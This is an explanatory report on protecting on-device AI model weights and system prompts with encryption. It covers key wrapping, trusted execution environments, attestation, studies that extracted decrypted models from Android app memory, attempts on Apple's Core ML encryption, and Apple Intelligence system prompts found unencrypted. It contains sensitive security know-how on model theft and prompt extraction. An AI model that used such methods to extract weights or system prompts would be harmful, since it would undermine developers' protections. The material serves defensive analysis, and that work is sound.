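# Encrypting model weights and system prompts on compromised devices, and the problem of protecting the keys

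## What encrypting a stored file protects, and where the key has to be

An AI model on a phone, a laptop or a company's own server is stored as a file. Most of that file is weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The device often also holds a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's input. Either one is easy to encrypt with standard, free tools. But the device must decrypt them to run the model, so it needs access to the key.

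Model weights are far larger than system prompts. According to *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models need gigabytes to hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Developers shrink models for small devices by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. At four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes 4 gigabytes. A system prompt of 2,000 English words takes about 12 kilobytes, over 300,000 times less. Almost any protected area of a device can hold a prompt of that size, but these areas are often too small for 4 gigabytes of weights.

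Developers want to keep the weights secret because training is expensive and copying costs nothing. A leaked system prompt reveals how a product works and what rules it follows, which helps anyone who wants to evade them. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a manufacturer that ships a model inside its devices and wants to hide the details from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". *LLM for Mobile* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that models on devices are more exposed than models in data centres because attackers can easily get hold of the hardware.

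Keeping a file secret is separate from protecting its integrity, which means ensuring that nobody has altered it. A developer who publishes a model's weights has no secret to keep but still wants users to run the genuine version. An attacker who can write to the system prompt file might delete a safety rule without caring what else the prompt contains. Small changes to weights can matter too. According to Huang and colleagues, flipping one bit in a four-bit model can change a weight by half its value or reverse its sign.

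### Stored, travelling and in use

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a white paper from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, distinguishes three states of data. Data at rest is in storage, data in transit is crossing a network, and data in use is being processed. A model is in transit when it is sent from the developer's server to a phone, at rest in the phone's flash storage, and in use when the app loads it into working memory to answer a question. The system prompt follows the same route, but while it is in use, the model also keeps intermediate results computed from it (in the KV cache).

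Encryption at rest protects only the stored file, and encryption in transit, which secure web pages use, protects the download. Neither protects data in working memory. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a provider of rented servers can read everything in the memory of a customer's virtual machine, even if the customer encrypts the disk and the network connection. On a phone or a laptop, the main operating system (Android, iOS, Linux or Windows) can likewise read the memory of every app, since it manages that memory.

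### Authenticated encryption

Stored files are usually encrypted with AES-GCM. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a block cipher, which uses a key to turn any 16-byte block into another 16-byte block. Without the key, nobody can feasibly work out which block it will produce. GCM, or Galois/Counter Mode, is a way of applying AES to data longer than one block. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) specified it for NIST, the US standards institute.

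The encrypting program starts with a secret key and an initialization vector (IV), normally 12 bytes long, which need not be secret. It appends a counter to the IV, encrypts the result with AES, raises the counter by one, encrypts again, and so on. This yields a long stream of random-looking bytes. The program then combines the stream with the file bit by bit using exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that undoes itself when applied twice. For each block:

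ciphertext = plaintext XOR AES(key, IV and counter)

Finally, GCM computes a tag, a checksum of up to 16 bytes that depends on the key, the ciphertext and any extra data that the developer wants to leave readable but protect from changes, such as a version number. To decrypt, a program recomputes the tag and compares it with the original. It returns the plaintext if the tags match, and only an error if anyone has changed even one bit. GCM thus provides both secrecy and integrity, a combination called authenticated encryption.

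The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, so encryption adds only 28 bytes to the 4 GB model, 12 for the IV and 16 for the tag. One call can encrypt at most about 64 gigabytes, so a model of several hundred gigabytes has to be split into pieces that are encrypted separately. Splitting is useful for smaller models too, because with a single tag for the whole file, the program must read all 4 gigabytes before it can verify any of it.

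GCM is notoriously weak when a developer encrypts two files with the same key and the same IV. The two keystreams are then identical, so XORing the ciphertexts cancels them out and leaves the XOR of the two plaintexts. Anyone who already has one of the files, such as a leaked older version of the model, can compute the other as far as their lengths overlap. Reusing an IV can also let an attacker forge tags, and Dworkin considered unique IVs almost as important as a secret key. NIST is now revising the standard, and its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announced that the new version will drop tags shorter than 96 bits, which the 2007 text permits for certain applications.

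A program checks the tag when it loads the file, so the tag doesn't protect against later changes to the weights in memory. An old version of the model with its old tag still passes unless the program also checks the version number. The same key both makes and checks tags, so an attacker who obtains it can replace the model as well as read it. A digital signature avoids this last problem because the device needs only a public key to check it, and the signing key stays with the developer.

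### Key wrapping, and where the chain of keys ends

Key wrapping means encrypting one key with another. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2012), a later part of the same NIST series, specifies a mode for this called AES Key Wrap, though ordinary authenticated encryption such as GCM may also work.

The developer encrypts the 4 GB model with a random 32-byte data key, and then has to hide only the key instead of the whole model. If the key is stored in the same folder as the model, anyone who copies the folder gets both. The developer therefore wraps (encrypts) the data key with a second 32-byte key. AES Key Wrap adds an 8-byte check value, and the resulting 40 bytes can be stored unprotected beside the model, because they are useless without the second key.

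The second key may be in the app's program code, where anyone who unpacks the app can look for it. The developer could encrypt the second key with a third, but would then have to store the third somewhere. However long the chain grows, the last key is not encrypted by another, and the device must be able to use that key or have another party use it.

On real devices, the chain of keys ends in hardware or on a server. Android's Keystore, the service that looks after keys for apps, uses hardware. According to the Android Open Source Project, the part of Keystore that runs in the main operating system stores only encrypted keys, which it can neither use nor reveal. A small trusted program, usually in a separate secure area of the main chip, has the raw keys and checks the conditions on each key before allowing its use. Alternatively, a server can keep the key and send it to the device when the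 model is about to run, preferably after some check on the device.

A server can also send a key to a phone's secure hardware. According to Android Developers' *Android Keystore system*, since Android 9 a phone can generate a key pair and give the public half to a server, which uses it to encrypt the key it wants to send. Only that phone can decrypt the key, and it does so inside the secure hardware, so the key never appears in readable form in the phone's ordinary memory.

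Wrapping saves a great deal of encryption and storage, although the last key is no easier to hide. Suppose the developer wants a different key for each of a million devices. Encrypting the model separately for each would produce a million 4-gigabyte files, or 4 petabytes. With wrapping, every device downloads the same encrypted model, and the developer makes a million 40-byte wrapped copies of the data key, or 40 megabytes. To change a device's wrapping key, the developer rewrites only that device's 40-byte copy.

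### Why the device gives the attacker a way in

The central argument against relying on encryption at rest runs as follows.

1. To run a model, the processor multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the input. It needs the weights' actual values. (Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far slower.)
2. Some code on the device must therefore turn the encrypted file into plaintext. That code either has the key or can call a service that applies the key for it.
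3. The plaintext then lies in memory that this code, or the code that runs the model, can read.
4. An attacker with the same powers as that code can read the same memory, take the same key or call the same service.

The attacker need not break any cryptography, and a longer key or a better cipher changes nothing.

Protecting only the key in hardware does not solve this problem. According to Android Developers, an attacker who takes over an app, or Android itself, cannot extract a key kept in secure hardware but may still be able to use it on that device. The Android Open Source Project's *Features* page adds that unextractable keys provide little security if an attacker can use them at will, though they are still better than keys an attacker can extract.

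How much secure hardware helps depends on what the key is for. A bank's app uses its key to sign each new payment, so an attacker who can use the key but not copy it loses that ability once the owner cleans the phone. A model is a fixed file, so an attacker who decrypts it once can keep the copy for ever. Secure hardware can limit how many times a key works between restarts, but the legitimate app needs at least one use, and one use is enough to steal the model. Giving each device its own key does not contain the damage either, because all the keys protect the same plaintext.

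Codemia's *Keep TensorFlow Model Encrypted on Android*, an unsigned tutorial for app developers, describes an app that creates a key in Keystore, has Keystore decrypt the model, receives the plaintext in a memory buffer and passes the buffer to the software that runs the model. The key stays safe, but an attacker who controls the phone can read the decrypted model from the app's memory. The tutorial recommends keeping the plaintext in memory as briefly as possible. This makes the attack harder, but a program that waits for each piece of the model to appear will eventually collect them all.

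### When the hardware treats the two differently

The argument assumes that the attacker can do everything the decrypting code can, so it fails where the hardware lets that code do things the attacker can't. To protect a model this way, the device must both decrypt and run it on the protected side. If only the key is kept there, the decrypted model returns to the unprotected side.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor and memory that the hardware isolates from the main operating system. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as an environment where outsiders cannot view the data in use, alter that data, or alter the running code. The protection has to begin in the hardware because a breach in any layer can undo the security of the layers above it; an app, for example, cannot protect its memory from the operating system that allocates it.

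In the server processors that ANSSI examined, the environment shares the machine's ordinary memory chips with everything else. The processor reads encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with the running program's key. The program works on the plaintext in isolation, and the processor encrypts the results before writing them back to memory. The operating system can still start and stop the program, but it can read the program's memory only as ciphertext.

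The hardware root key is a secret fixed in the chip. The device derives its other protected keys from it or wraps them with it, so the chain of wrapped keys ends there. Software can make the hardware use the root key but has no instruction for reading it. Anyone who extracts it, or keeps a copy from the factory, can unwrap whatever depends on it.

Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, about which software a device or an isolated environment is running. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It adds details such as the processor model and firmware version, then signs everything with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A remote party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. Birkholz and colleagues apply this to AI models by having the protected environment in the device attest itself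 to the manufacturer's server, which then releases either the model or the key to an encrypted model already stored on the device. Releasing a key only after such a check is called key release. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't assess its quality, so a genuine program with a security hole passes.

Some hardware called a TEE cannot do this. ANSSI left Arm TrustZone, the secure area in most phone chips, out of its analysis because TrustZone does not itself measure the code inside and attest it to a remote party. The Confidential Computing Consortium treats attestation as optional for a TEE, but requires it in its definition of confidential computing.

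The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For an app that decrypts its own model, it includes the app, the whole operating system and the chip. A TEE reduces it to the chip, its firmware and the code inside the environment. Each program a developer moves inside enlarges it again, which is a drawback for language models because they need a lot of supporting software to run.

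An attacker outside closed memory can still learn secrets by measuring how the program inside behaves. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that works through a secret number bit by bit, doing one operation for each 0 and two for each 1. The 1s take longer and draw more power, so someone who records the power use can work out the number. Adding a dummy operation for every 0 prevents this leak. Partly because of such leaks, known as side channels, ANSSI judges the technology too weak against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator, though it values it as an extra layer of defence.

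### Five attackers

Whether a design works depends on whom it is supposed to keep out. Five attackers cover the cases that matter for models on devices.

| Attacker | Powers | Effect of encrypting the stored file |
|---|---|---|
| Thief of a switched-off device | Reads the storage, but has no running system to attack | Keeps the thief out, provided the storage does not also contain a usable key |
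| Another app | Runs its own code within the limits that the operating system sets | Helps if the app can reach the file but not the key |
| Intruder or owner who controls the main operating system | Reads any app's memory and calls any service in its name | None, unless decryption and the model both run in a TEE |
| Someone with laboratory access to the hardware | Opens the case, taps the memory connections or probes the chip | None against a running device, unless the hardware resists physical attack |
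| Someone who only queries the model | Sends inputs and reads the answers | None, since the device decrypts the model on this person's behalf |

A thief may switch the device on and try to become the third attacker, for instance by installing a different operating system. According to the Android Open Source Project, Android's secure hardware defends against this by tying every key to the device's lock state and to the public key that verifies its operating system. If either changes, existing keys stop working. An attacker who breaks into the original system while it is running changes neither, so the keys still work.

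Someone who only asks the model questions may get it to repeat its system prompt, or may collect enough answers to train an imitation. Defending against these attacks requires shaping the model's behaviour or limiting its use.

ANSSI also considers an attacker at the manufacturer, or in its supply chain, who has a copy of the keys in the hardware. No design on the device can exclude this attacker, and chip vendors don't promise to protect against it. Every scheme that relies on a hardware root key therefore requires trusting the company that made the chip.

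The third attacker may be an intruder who has taken over the owner's phone, or the owner. In the first case, the owner and the developer want the same thing, so the owner will install updates, choose a decent PIN and report the theft. Android can use the owner's PIN or password to protect certain keys, so that they are unavailable while the phone is locked. This doesn't stop an owner who is the attacker, because the owner knows the PIN. The owner can also break the operating system's restrictions, keep the device offline so that no update arrives, and work on it for months. If the first device breaks, the owner can buy another. The owner only has to succeed on one device, since all customers have the same weights, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

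## Phone apps that encrypt their own models

The simplest way to protect a model on a phone is for the developer to encrypt the model file in the app's installation package and have the installed app decrypt it into its own ordinary memory. This needs no special hardware or help from the phone's maker. The main evidence on how well it works is *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a study of 46,753 Android apps. Of the apps that contained machine-learning models, 41% did not encrypt them. The researchers then attacked apps that did encrypt their models, and recovered models from 18 of the 29 in which they got the model to run.

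### Counting the apps that encrypt

The researchers collected new and trending apps from Google Play and recently updated apps from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their program, ModelXRay, unpacks each app without running it. ModelXRay searches the app's libraries for the names of machine-learning frameworks (the software that loads and runs models, such as TensorFlow or Caffe), then picks out files larger than 8 kilobytes whose names or folders suggest a model.

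To decide whether a model is encrypted, ModelXRay computes the file's entropy, a measure of how evenly its bytes are spread over the 256 possible values. If p_i is the share of bytes with value i, then:

entropy = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy reaches its maximum of 8 bits per byte when all byte values are equally common. Encrypted data looks random and comes very close to this maximum, while unencrypted models typically score between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99 and used file types to rule out compressed files, which also score high. They did not count obfuscation, such as stripping the descriptive text from a model, because a thief can run an obfuscated model without understanding it.

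| Store | Apps collected | Apps with models | Apps that encrypt them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 47 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 78 | 49% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 741 | 66% |
| All | 46,753 | 1,468 | 866 | 59% |

The counts of encrypting apps in each store come from Sun and colleagues' conference slides. The paper gives Tencent's share as 59%, which does not match those counts. The other 602 apps stored their models in plaintext, so anyone could get a model by downloading and unpacking the app.

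The paper also counts individual models, since one app may contain several. It reports that 77% of them are unprotected, but the numbers printed beside that figure, 4,254 of 6,522, come to 65%.

Encryption was most common in apps whose developers had bought their models from a specialist. More than 79% of the apps that used software from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition models, had protected models, compared with around 20% of those that used TensorFlow, which Google gives away.

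The 41% figure is approximate because ModelXRay misses some apps and misclassifies others. It missed 30 of 219 known machine-learning apps because they used frameworks that were not on its list. When the researchers looked more closely at 23 Google Play apps that it had classed as encrypting their models, they found that two did not encrypt anything and one did not use machine learning.

### Recovering the models from memory

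A second program, ModelXtractor, tested the encryption against an attacker who installs the app on their own phone and uses an off-the-shelf tool for inspecting running apps. It copied the model from the app's memory after the app had decrypted it, so it didn't need to find the key or break the cipher. The researchers allowed two hours per app, and some camera apps took less than an hour. They checked each copied model by opening it with public model-reading software and comparing its size with that of the encrypted file.

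The researchers selected 82 of the 866 encrypting apps: 23 at random from Google Play, and 59 from the Chinese stores, where they favoured widely used models. The model ran in only 29 of the 82, so the attack could not be tested on the rest. Many of the Chinese apps were for banking or loans, and would not start their machine-learning features until the user registered a local phone number or bank account.

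ModelXtractor recovered models from 18 of these 29 apps, or 62%. The paper gives the success rate as 66%, although both the paper and the slides state the total as 18. The 66% may come from the slides' counts by framework, which add up to 19. The right denominator is 29 because the other 53 apps did not test the encryption. The researchers attributed the 11 failures to the limits of their tool, which they had deliberately kept simple. A more skilled attacker might have recovered some of those models too.

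The researchers compared fingerprints of the encrypted files and found the models from the 18 apps in 347 apps, or 40% of those that encrypt (the paper prints 43%). They did not attack all 347, but a thief would need to extract each model from only one app. The most widely shared model in the whole collection, which checks that a camera is pointed at a live person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. The researchers deliberately chose popular models, so those in a random sample of the same size would probably have appeared in fewer apps.

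### Keys that come with the app

Sun and colleagues' results show that vendors often used one key for many customers, although the study did not trace where each app kept its key. Only 22% of the encrypted models were unique to one app, and the rest appeared as identical encrypted files in several apps. Identical encrypted files open with the same key, so a key taken from one of these apps would also decrypt the model in the others. A key inside an installation package has a similar weakness, since everyone who downloads the package receives the same key.

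Some vendors tried to control who could use the decryption key by selling licences to app developers. The vendor's software checked the licence before releasing the key. But developers usually shipped the licence file unprotected inside the app, so someone who copied it could use the vendor's software, and the models in it, without paying. The researchers saw this in software from SenseTime and other vendors, and estimated that it affected hundreds of apps.

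A developer can keep the key out of the app package by fetching it from a server, by letting the phone's platform manage it (as Apple does for Core ML models), or by storing it in the phone's secure hardware. None of these would have stopped ModelXtractor if the app still received the decrypted model in its memory.

Extra layers of encryption did not protect the models either. One app used Anyline's text-recognition software, which encrypted both the model and the code that decrypted and ran it. ModelXtractor's usual method failed, but the researchers found the decrypted model elsewhere in the app's memory. A loan app encrypted each model, packed the encrypted models into larger files and encrypted those too. The researchers recovered six models from the app's two files.

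The third case was a malware detector whose developer had left the model unencrypted but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model expects as input, such as the permissions an app requests. Without the list, a thief would have a working model but would not know what inputs to give it. The app had to decrypt the list to use it, and the researchers captured the list then.

Sun and colleagues reported their findings to 12 large vendors, including Google, Facebook and Tencent. Five replied. Two of them had been unaware of the leaks or their impact, and two knew of the problem but had no good solution.

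### How long the plaintext stays in memory

The paper lists 15 of the recovered models, and ModelXtractor captured 12 of them in memory that the app was about to release. Releasing memory does not erase it, and its contents can survive until another program or another part of the app overwrites them. These apps had finished with the decrypted file but had not wiped it. Other apps released the memory late or never.

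Wiping the plaintext promptly helps against an attacker who can copy the app's memory only once. Suppose an app runs for an hour and needs the decrypted file for one second. If it wipes the file after that second, a copy taken at a random moment has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of containing the model, whereas if it never wipes the file, a copy taken at almost any later moment will contain it. Wiping also keeps the model out of most crash reports and away from an intruder who gains access afterward.

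An attacker who controls the phone can start the app as often as they like and stop it at the moment of decryption. Even if the app wipes the decrypted file, another copy of the weights may remain, because the framework needs them for as long as the app uses the model. A camera filter, for instance, may run its model on every frame of a video.

The app could also decrypt each part of the model just before using it and wipe it straight afterwards. This might be fast enough for a small face-detection model. But a typical language model uses almost all its weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word). An app with a 4-gigabyte model would have to decrypt 4 gigabytes per token, or 40 gigabytes a second to write ten tokens a second. An attacker who can pause the app could still collect the parts one by one.

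### What a stolen model costs its owner

Sun and colleagues estimated the financial damage for four unnamed apps. They added up the cost of developing the model, the licence fee, the revenue lost to competitors, and the losses if attackers study the stolen model and learn to fool it. For the last two, they multiplied a company's revenue by an impact factor between 0 and 1, chosen from a three-point scale.

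The total potential losses ranged from $564,000 for a translation app to $19.3 million for a shopping app that used its model to verify customers' identities. The shopping company would lose $18 million of that if people could get past the check. The company that made the model could lose about $1.2 million.

These figures are rough. The researchers call the analysis subjective and did not have the companies' actual costs or revenues. They also count development spending as a loss, but the owner has spent that money whether or not anyone steals the model, so it is better seen as what the thief saves. Excluding development spending, the model makers' losses range from $10,000 to about $1 million. The estimate is more useful for showing who bears the losses. When a model controls access to something, the company relying on it can lose far more than the company that built it.

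### Later studies and language models

Researchers still rely on these measurements. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on reconstructing models from compiled programs, repeats the 41% and 66% figures. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a paper on language models on phones, cites an earlier study, apparently this one, for the claim that most apps leave their models completely unprotected. Sun and colleagues' counts show this for most models, but not for most apps.

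Newer work is mixed on how easily attackers can recover encrypted models. *THEMIS* (2025) marks models so that their owners can recognize stolen copies, which required extracting the models first. In a pilot test on several apps, an existing technique for taking encrypted models from memory failed on nearly half of them. The paper notes that developers can write their own decryption routines, so no tool can have a complete list of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on phone models by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, likewise concludes that theft remains "far from trivial" where developers use custom encryption or unusual frameworks.

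Automated tools have improved as well. *NeuroDeX* reports that a tool called DeMistify, which extracts models from apps and reuses the services built around them, ran about 83% of the models. That figure is not directly comparable with the 18 of 29 apps whose encrypted models the researchers copied from memory. Custom encryption seems to raise the effort needed for each app and to defeat tools built for common frameworks, but the plaintext that a determined attacker is looking for still exists.

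The 2020 study predates language models on phones. The models it recovered were at most 20 megabytes, so a 4-gigabyte language model is at least 200 times larger. Copying it takes longer, but an attacker with their own phone has plenty of time. Size is a bigger problem for the defender, who must keep gigabytes of weights ready in memory for the app to answer quickly.

Sun and colleagues considered secure hardware the most promising protection, but code inside a phone's trusted execution environment could not easily or efficiently use the phone's graphics processor. Of the 1,468 apps with models, 797 used that processor to run their models faster.

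## Apple's Core ML encryption and its key server

Core ML is Apple's framework for running machine-learning models inside apps on iPhones, iPads and Macs. Since 2020 it has let developers encrypt a model with a key that Apple stores and delivers, so the key does not come with the app. The operating system decrypts the model. A security consultant who examined the scheme in January 2026 failed to get the key, but he could still run other developers' encrypted models on his own inputs.

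### From the developer's computer to the phone

Katti and Durant (2020), in *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*, presented the scheme at Apple's developer conference. It works like this:

1. The developer opens the model in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and asks for a key. Apple's cloud service generates one, stores it and sends a copy back as a small file. The key belongs to the developer's team account, which must also be the account that builds the app.
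2. When Xcode builds the app, it compiles the model into the form that devices run and then encrypts it. According to Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, the developer only has to add one setting that points to the key file.
3. Users receive the encrypted model inside the app, or the app downloads it later from Apple's cloud.
4. The first time the app loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it on the device. Later loads don't need a network connection.
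5. At each load, Core ML decrypts the model into memory. The file in storage stays encrypted.

Because of the fourth step, if someone installs an app at home and first opens its camera filter on a plane, the filter won't work. In the forum thread *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, a developer asked whether the phone could fetch the key during installation. The accepted answer was that the key arrives only when the app loads the model, so the app should load the model the first time the user opens the app.

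The key ends up in at least three places: Apple's server, the developer's key file and each device that has loaded the model. Durant suggested that developers share the key file with colleagues through their team's secure key repository. Anyone who breaks into that repository can decrypt the model without attacking a phone.

All users of an app share one key, so extracting it from a single phone would again be enough to decrypt the model. Katti and Durant did not mention Apple checking that a phone is uncompromised before sending it the key. The phone then keeps the key, so Apple would have no obvious way to take it back if the owner later jailbroke the phone.

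### The attempt to get the key

Dawid Pastuszak of the security company Securing writes in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (2026) that a thief can easily take an unencrypted Core ML model out of an app and, with some reverse engineering, make it work in another app, though only on Apple's devices.

For encrypted models, Pastuszak studied Apple's compiler and the key file that developers receive, and found that the cipher is AES with a 128-bit key. Nobody can feasibly guess a key of that length, so he looked for a way to get it from the device. There, both the delivery of the key and the decryption go through FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system. (He writes that Xcode uploads the key to Apple, whereas Katti and Durant said that Apple generates it and sends Xcode a copy. Either way, both sides have it.)

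He could see that the device's request to Apple's server identifies the key, the model and the developer's team. He hoped to alter the request so that the server would return the key in readable form, but Apple had obfuscated the code that builds the request, deliberately making it hard to follow. Apple had also obfuscated the code that handles the stored key. He did not get the key by either route.

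This is encouraging for developers, but it is one consultant's attempt. Obfuscation only slows an attacker down, so someone with more time might get further. His article also doesn't say whether hardware protects the key or whether the only protection is that FairPlay's code is hard to read.

He did not need the key to run an encrypted model. He took control of an app while it was running and called its model directly, with inputs that he chose. The operating system had already decrypted the model for the app, so it returned outputs to him as it would have to the app. He called the method ugly, but it let him use models that other people had encrypted. He gives no figures for how fast it was or how many apps he tried.

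Pastuszak does not report trying to copy the decrypted weights from memory, which is how Sun and colleagues recovered models from Android apps. Katti and Durant confirmed that the decrypted model is in memory while the app uses it. It is still unknown whether FairPlay makes the model harder to copy from memory than it is on Android.

### Copying a model and using it

Pastuszak's result shows that copy protection can stop people from taking the weights and still leave the model open to anyone who controls the phone. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants.

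| Attacker's aim | With a copy of the weights | With control of the running app only |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model without paying | Possible on any suitable hardware | Possible on a phone that has the app |
| Build it into a competing product | Possible | Impractical, since every customer would need the original app and a way to control it |
| Retrain or alter it | Possible | Not possible without access to the weights |
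| Find inputs that fool it | Possible, by calculating them from the weights | Possible, by trial and error |
| Train an imitation | Unnecessary | Possible with enough answers |

An attacker can make a lot of progress by trial and error on a phone. If a model takes 50 milliseconds per answer, one phone can produce about 1.7 million answers a day. A company that runs its model on a server can count each customer's queries and cut off anyone who sends too many, but it can't do this when the model runs on the attacker's phone, because the queries never reach the company.

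Preventing copies of a model helps a developer who sells a photo filter, because the developer's main fear is that a competitor will ship the same filter. It helps much less when the model is used for security, like the shopping app's identity check in Sun and colleagues' study. An attacker who can test the check privately, as often as needed, may learn to fool it without having the weights.

### When the key does not arrive

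Developers' posts on Apple's forums give some idea of the problems that can arise in operating the scheme. Each is one developer's account of one app, so the posts show what can go wrong but not how often.

In July 2025 a developer reported that the models in a released app had stopped loading, although nobody had changed the code. The thread, *ML models failed to decrypt and load* (2025), quotes the error "No records found" from Apple's key server. The developer could have re-encrypted the models with a new key, but existing users would have needed an app update. Another developer replied that all their team's users had met the same error and that loading had returned to normal the next day, and suspected an outage at Apple. This was the accepted answer and the only reply, so Apple did not confirm the cause in the thread.

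The reports are hard to reconcile with Katti and Durant's description. If phones never need to fetch a key twice, an outage should affect only people loading a model for the first time, but the second developer wrote that it had affected everyone. Perhaps phones sometimes discard or renew their stored keys, but neither developer knew.

In July 2025, another developer reported on Apple's *Core ML* forum that their key stopped working about every three months, with the same error. Each time, the developer created a new key, re-encrypted the model and released an update, which worked until the next failure. The developer asked whether Apple's keys expire. Katti and Durant had not mentioned any expiry date.

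A May 2025 post on the same page describes models that failed to load on one computer but loaded for everyone else on the team. Restarting the machine, changing networks and creating new keys did not help. The developer quoted a comment in Apple's code that the usual cause is the key server's configuration and that the app "cannot do much about it". In an older thread, *Fetching decryption key from server failed* (2023), the key server returned error 503 (service temporarily unavailable) after the developer updated an app that had previously worked.

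The sample code in Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*, the web page for the 2020 talk, treats every failed key fetch as a network failure. An app that follows it might tell users to check their connection when the fault is on Apple's side.

### When decryption fails on the device

Having the key doesn't guarantee that the model will load. In June 2022 a developer found that an iPhone could load the same encrypted model 99 times after a restart but failed on the 100th attempt. The accepted answer in *CoreML model decryption fails after repeatedly loading the same model (iOS)* said "we limit the number of active decrypt sessions for every app", and the "we" suggests that the answer came from Apple. Each loaded model uses one session, and the developer's test program wasn't releasing the old ones. A small change to the program fixed the problem.

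The app is less likely to be at fault in a report from June 2026. In *Encrypted CoreML model load failed with error* (2026), the developer of an image-processing app described repeatedly launching the app, loading a model and forcing the app to close. After a few hundred rounds, the model no longer loaded. An operating system is supposed to reclaim everything an app was using when the app ends, so the developer concluded that the system was losing track of sessions. Reinstalling the app helped for a while, and restarting the device helped for longer.

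The developer then found that the failures stopped if the app released its model before closing. An app can't always do this, because it may crash or the system may kill it to free memory. *Encrypted CoreML model load failed with error* contains no answer from Apple, and the developer complained that the problem had existed for more than four years.

It may be older still. In *CoreML fails to decrypt a model* (2021), a developer with ten encrypted models reported that the app crashed after six or seven launches and worked again about ten hours later. The developer thought the iPhone was blocking the app for suspicious behaviour. A limited supply of sessions that the system was slow to release would also explain the crashes. The error number was the same as in 2022 and 2026, and if the app loaded all ten models at each launch, it had loaded models 60 or 70 times before it crashed.

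Some encrypted models fail from the start in settings where the unencrypted version works:

- In September 2025 a developer's encrypted model loaded on MacBook Airs with Apple's M2 and M4 chips but not on a 2019 MacBook Air with an Intel chip. The error in *Core ML model decryption on Intel chips* (2025) was that the platform did not support the operation. The developer had found nothing in Apple's documentation about Intel support.
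- Developers in *Encrypted CoreML model load fails with vague error* could not load encrypted models from a framework, a package of code and files inside an app. One of them traced the problem to iOS 14.5, and found that it persisted in 14.6. Moving the models into the main part of the app solved it.
- In the undated thread *App cannot run encrypted model with CPU only*, a model failed when the app restricted it to the main processor. The developer wanted that restriction because the other processors changed the accuracy of the results.

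### Developers who use their own encryption

Some developers avoid Apple's key server by encrypting the model themselves. According to *Encrypting CoreML*, a prog.world tutorial, a company may do this to deliver models from its own servers, compare versions on different groups of users, or support phones too old for Apple's scheme. Its security policy may also forbid storing valuable material with Apple. In the tutorial's design, the app fetches a key from the company's server, decrypts the model into a temporary folder, loads it and deletes the folder, so the plaintext is briefly in the phone's storage.

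*MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model*, a post apparently from around June 2026, describes one developer's attempt to avoid this. The app received an encrypted model and its key from the developer's server, decrypted the model with AES-GCM and passed it to Core ML without writing it to storage. The answers were correct, but each took much longer than usual, though the developer gives no timings. When the app instead wrote the decrypted model to a temporary folder and had Core ML compile it there, the same model ran fast on the same device. The developer asked whether Apple supports any way to get that speed without writing the decrypted model to storage, and the thread shows no reply.

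Another drawback of the slow method was that the app had to keep the decrypted data in memory for as long as it used the model. If the app wiped the data after loading, the model produced invalid numbers or crashed.

Apple has since introduced Core AI, a framework that may change these choices. InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) describes it as the official successor to Core ML, able to run language models with up to 70 billion weights on Apple's own chips. Apple still documents encryption for Core ML. Levine's *Meet Core AI* (2026), which introduced the new framework to developers, doesn't mention encryption, so it is unclear whether Core AI offers it.

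Levine explained that Core AI adapts each model to the user's device and caches the result so that later loads are faster. An encryption scheme for Core AI would have to cover these cached versions as well as the file the developer ships.

### What central key management gives and adds

With Apple's scheme, someone who unpacks the app finds no key in it. Developers don't have to run a key server or write any cryptographic code, and many would not encrypt at all if they had to. The scheme covers only the model, so a system prompt that the app stores as separate text needs its own protection.

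In return, the developer depends on Apple. Every new user needs a network connection and a working key server before the model will load, and a fault in that server can disable many unrelated apps at once. The developer can't repair the server, and replacing a key means releasing an update and waiting for users to install it. Katti advised developers who download models from Apple's cloud to have a fallback for when a model is unavailable, and the same advice suits encrypted models. An app could include a simpler, unencrypted model that its developer would not mind others copying, and use it until the key arrives.

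## System prompts stored on the device

In August 2024 a tester of the macOS 15.1 beta found what looked like the system prompts for Apple Intelligence, Apple's built-in AI features, unencrypted in a system folder. They were in JSON files, which any text editor can open. The tester posted the discovery on Reddit, and technology sites soon reprinted several of the prompts.

### What the files contained

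MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* printed the prompts behind features in Mail and Photos. In Mail, the model picks out the questions in an incoming email, phrases each in at most eight words, and suggests answers of about two words. In Photos, it writes a story to go with the user's pictures, and the prompt forbids religious, political, violent, sexual or sad content. Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, quoted what appeared to be part of a safety filter for image requests, which lists 12 categories the model should label unsafe.

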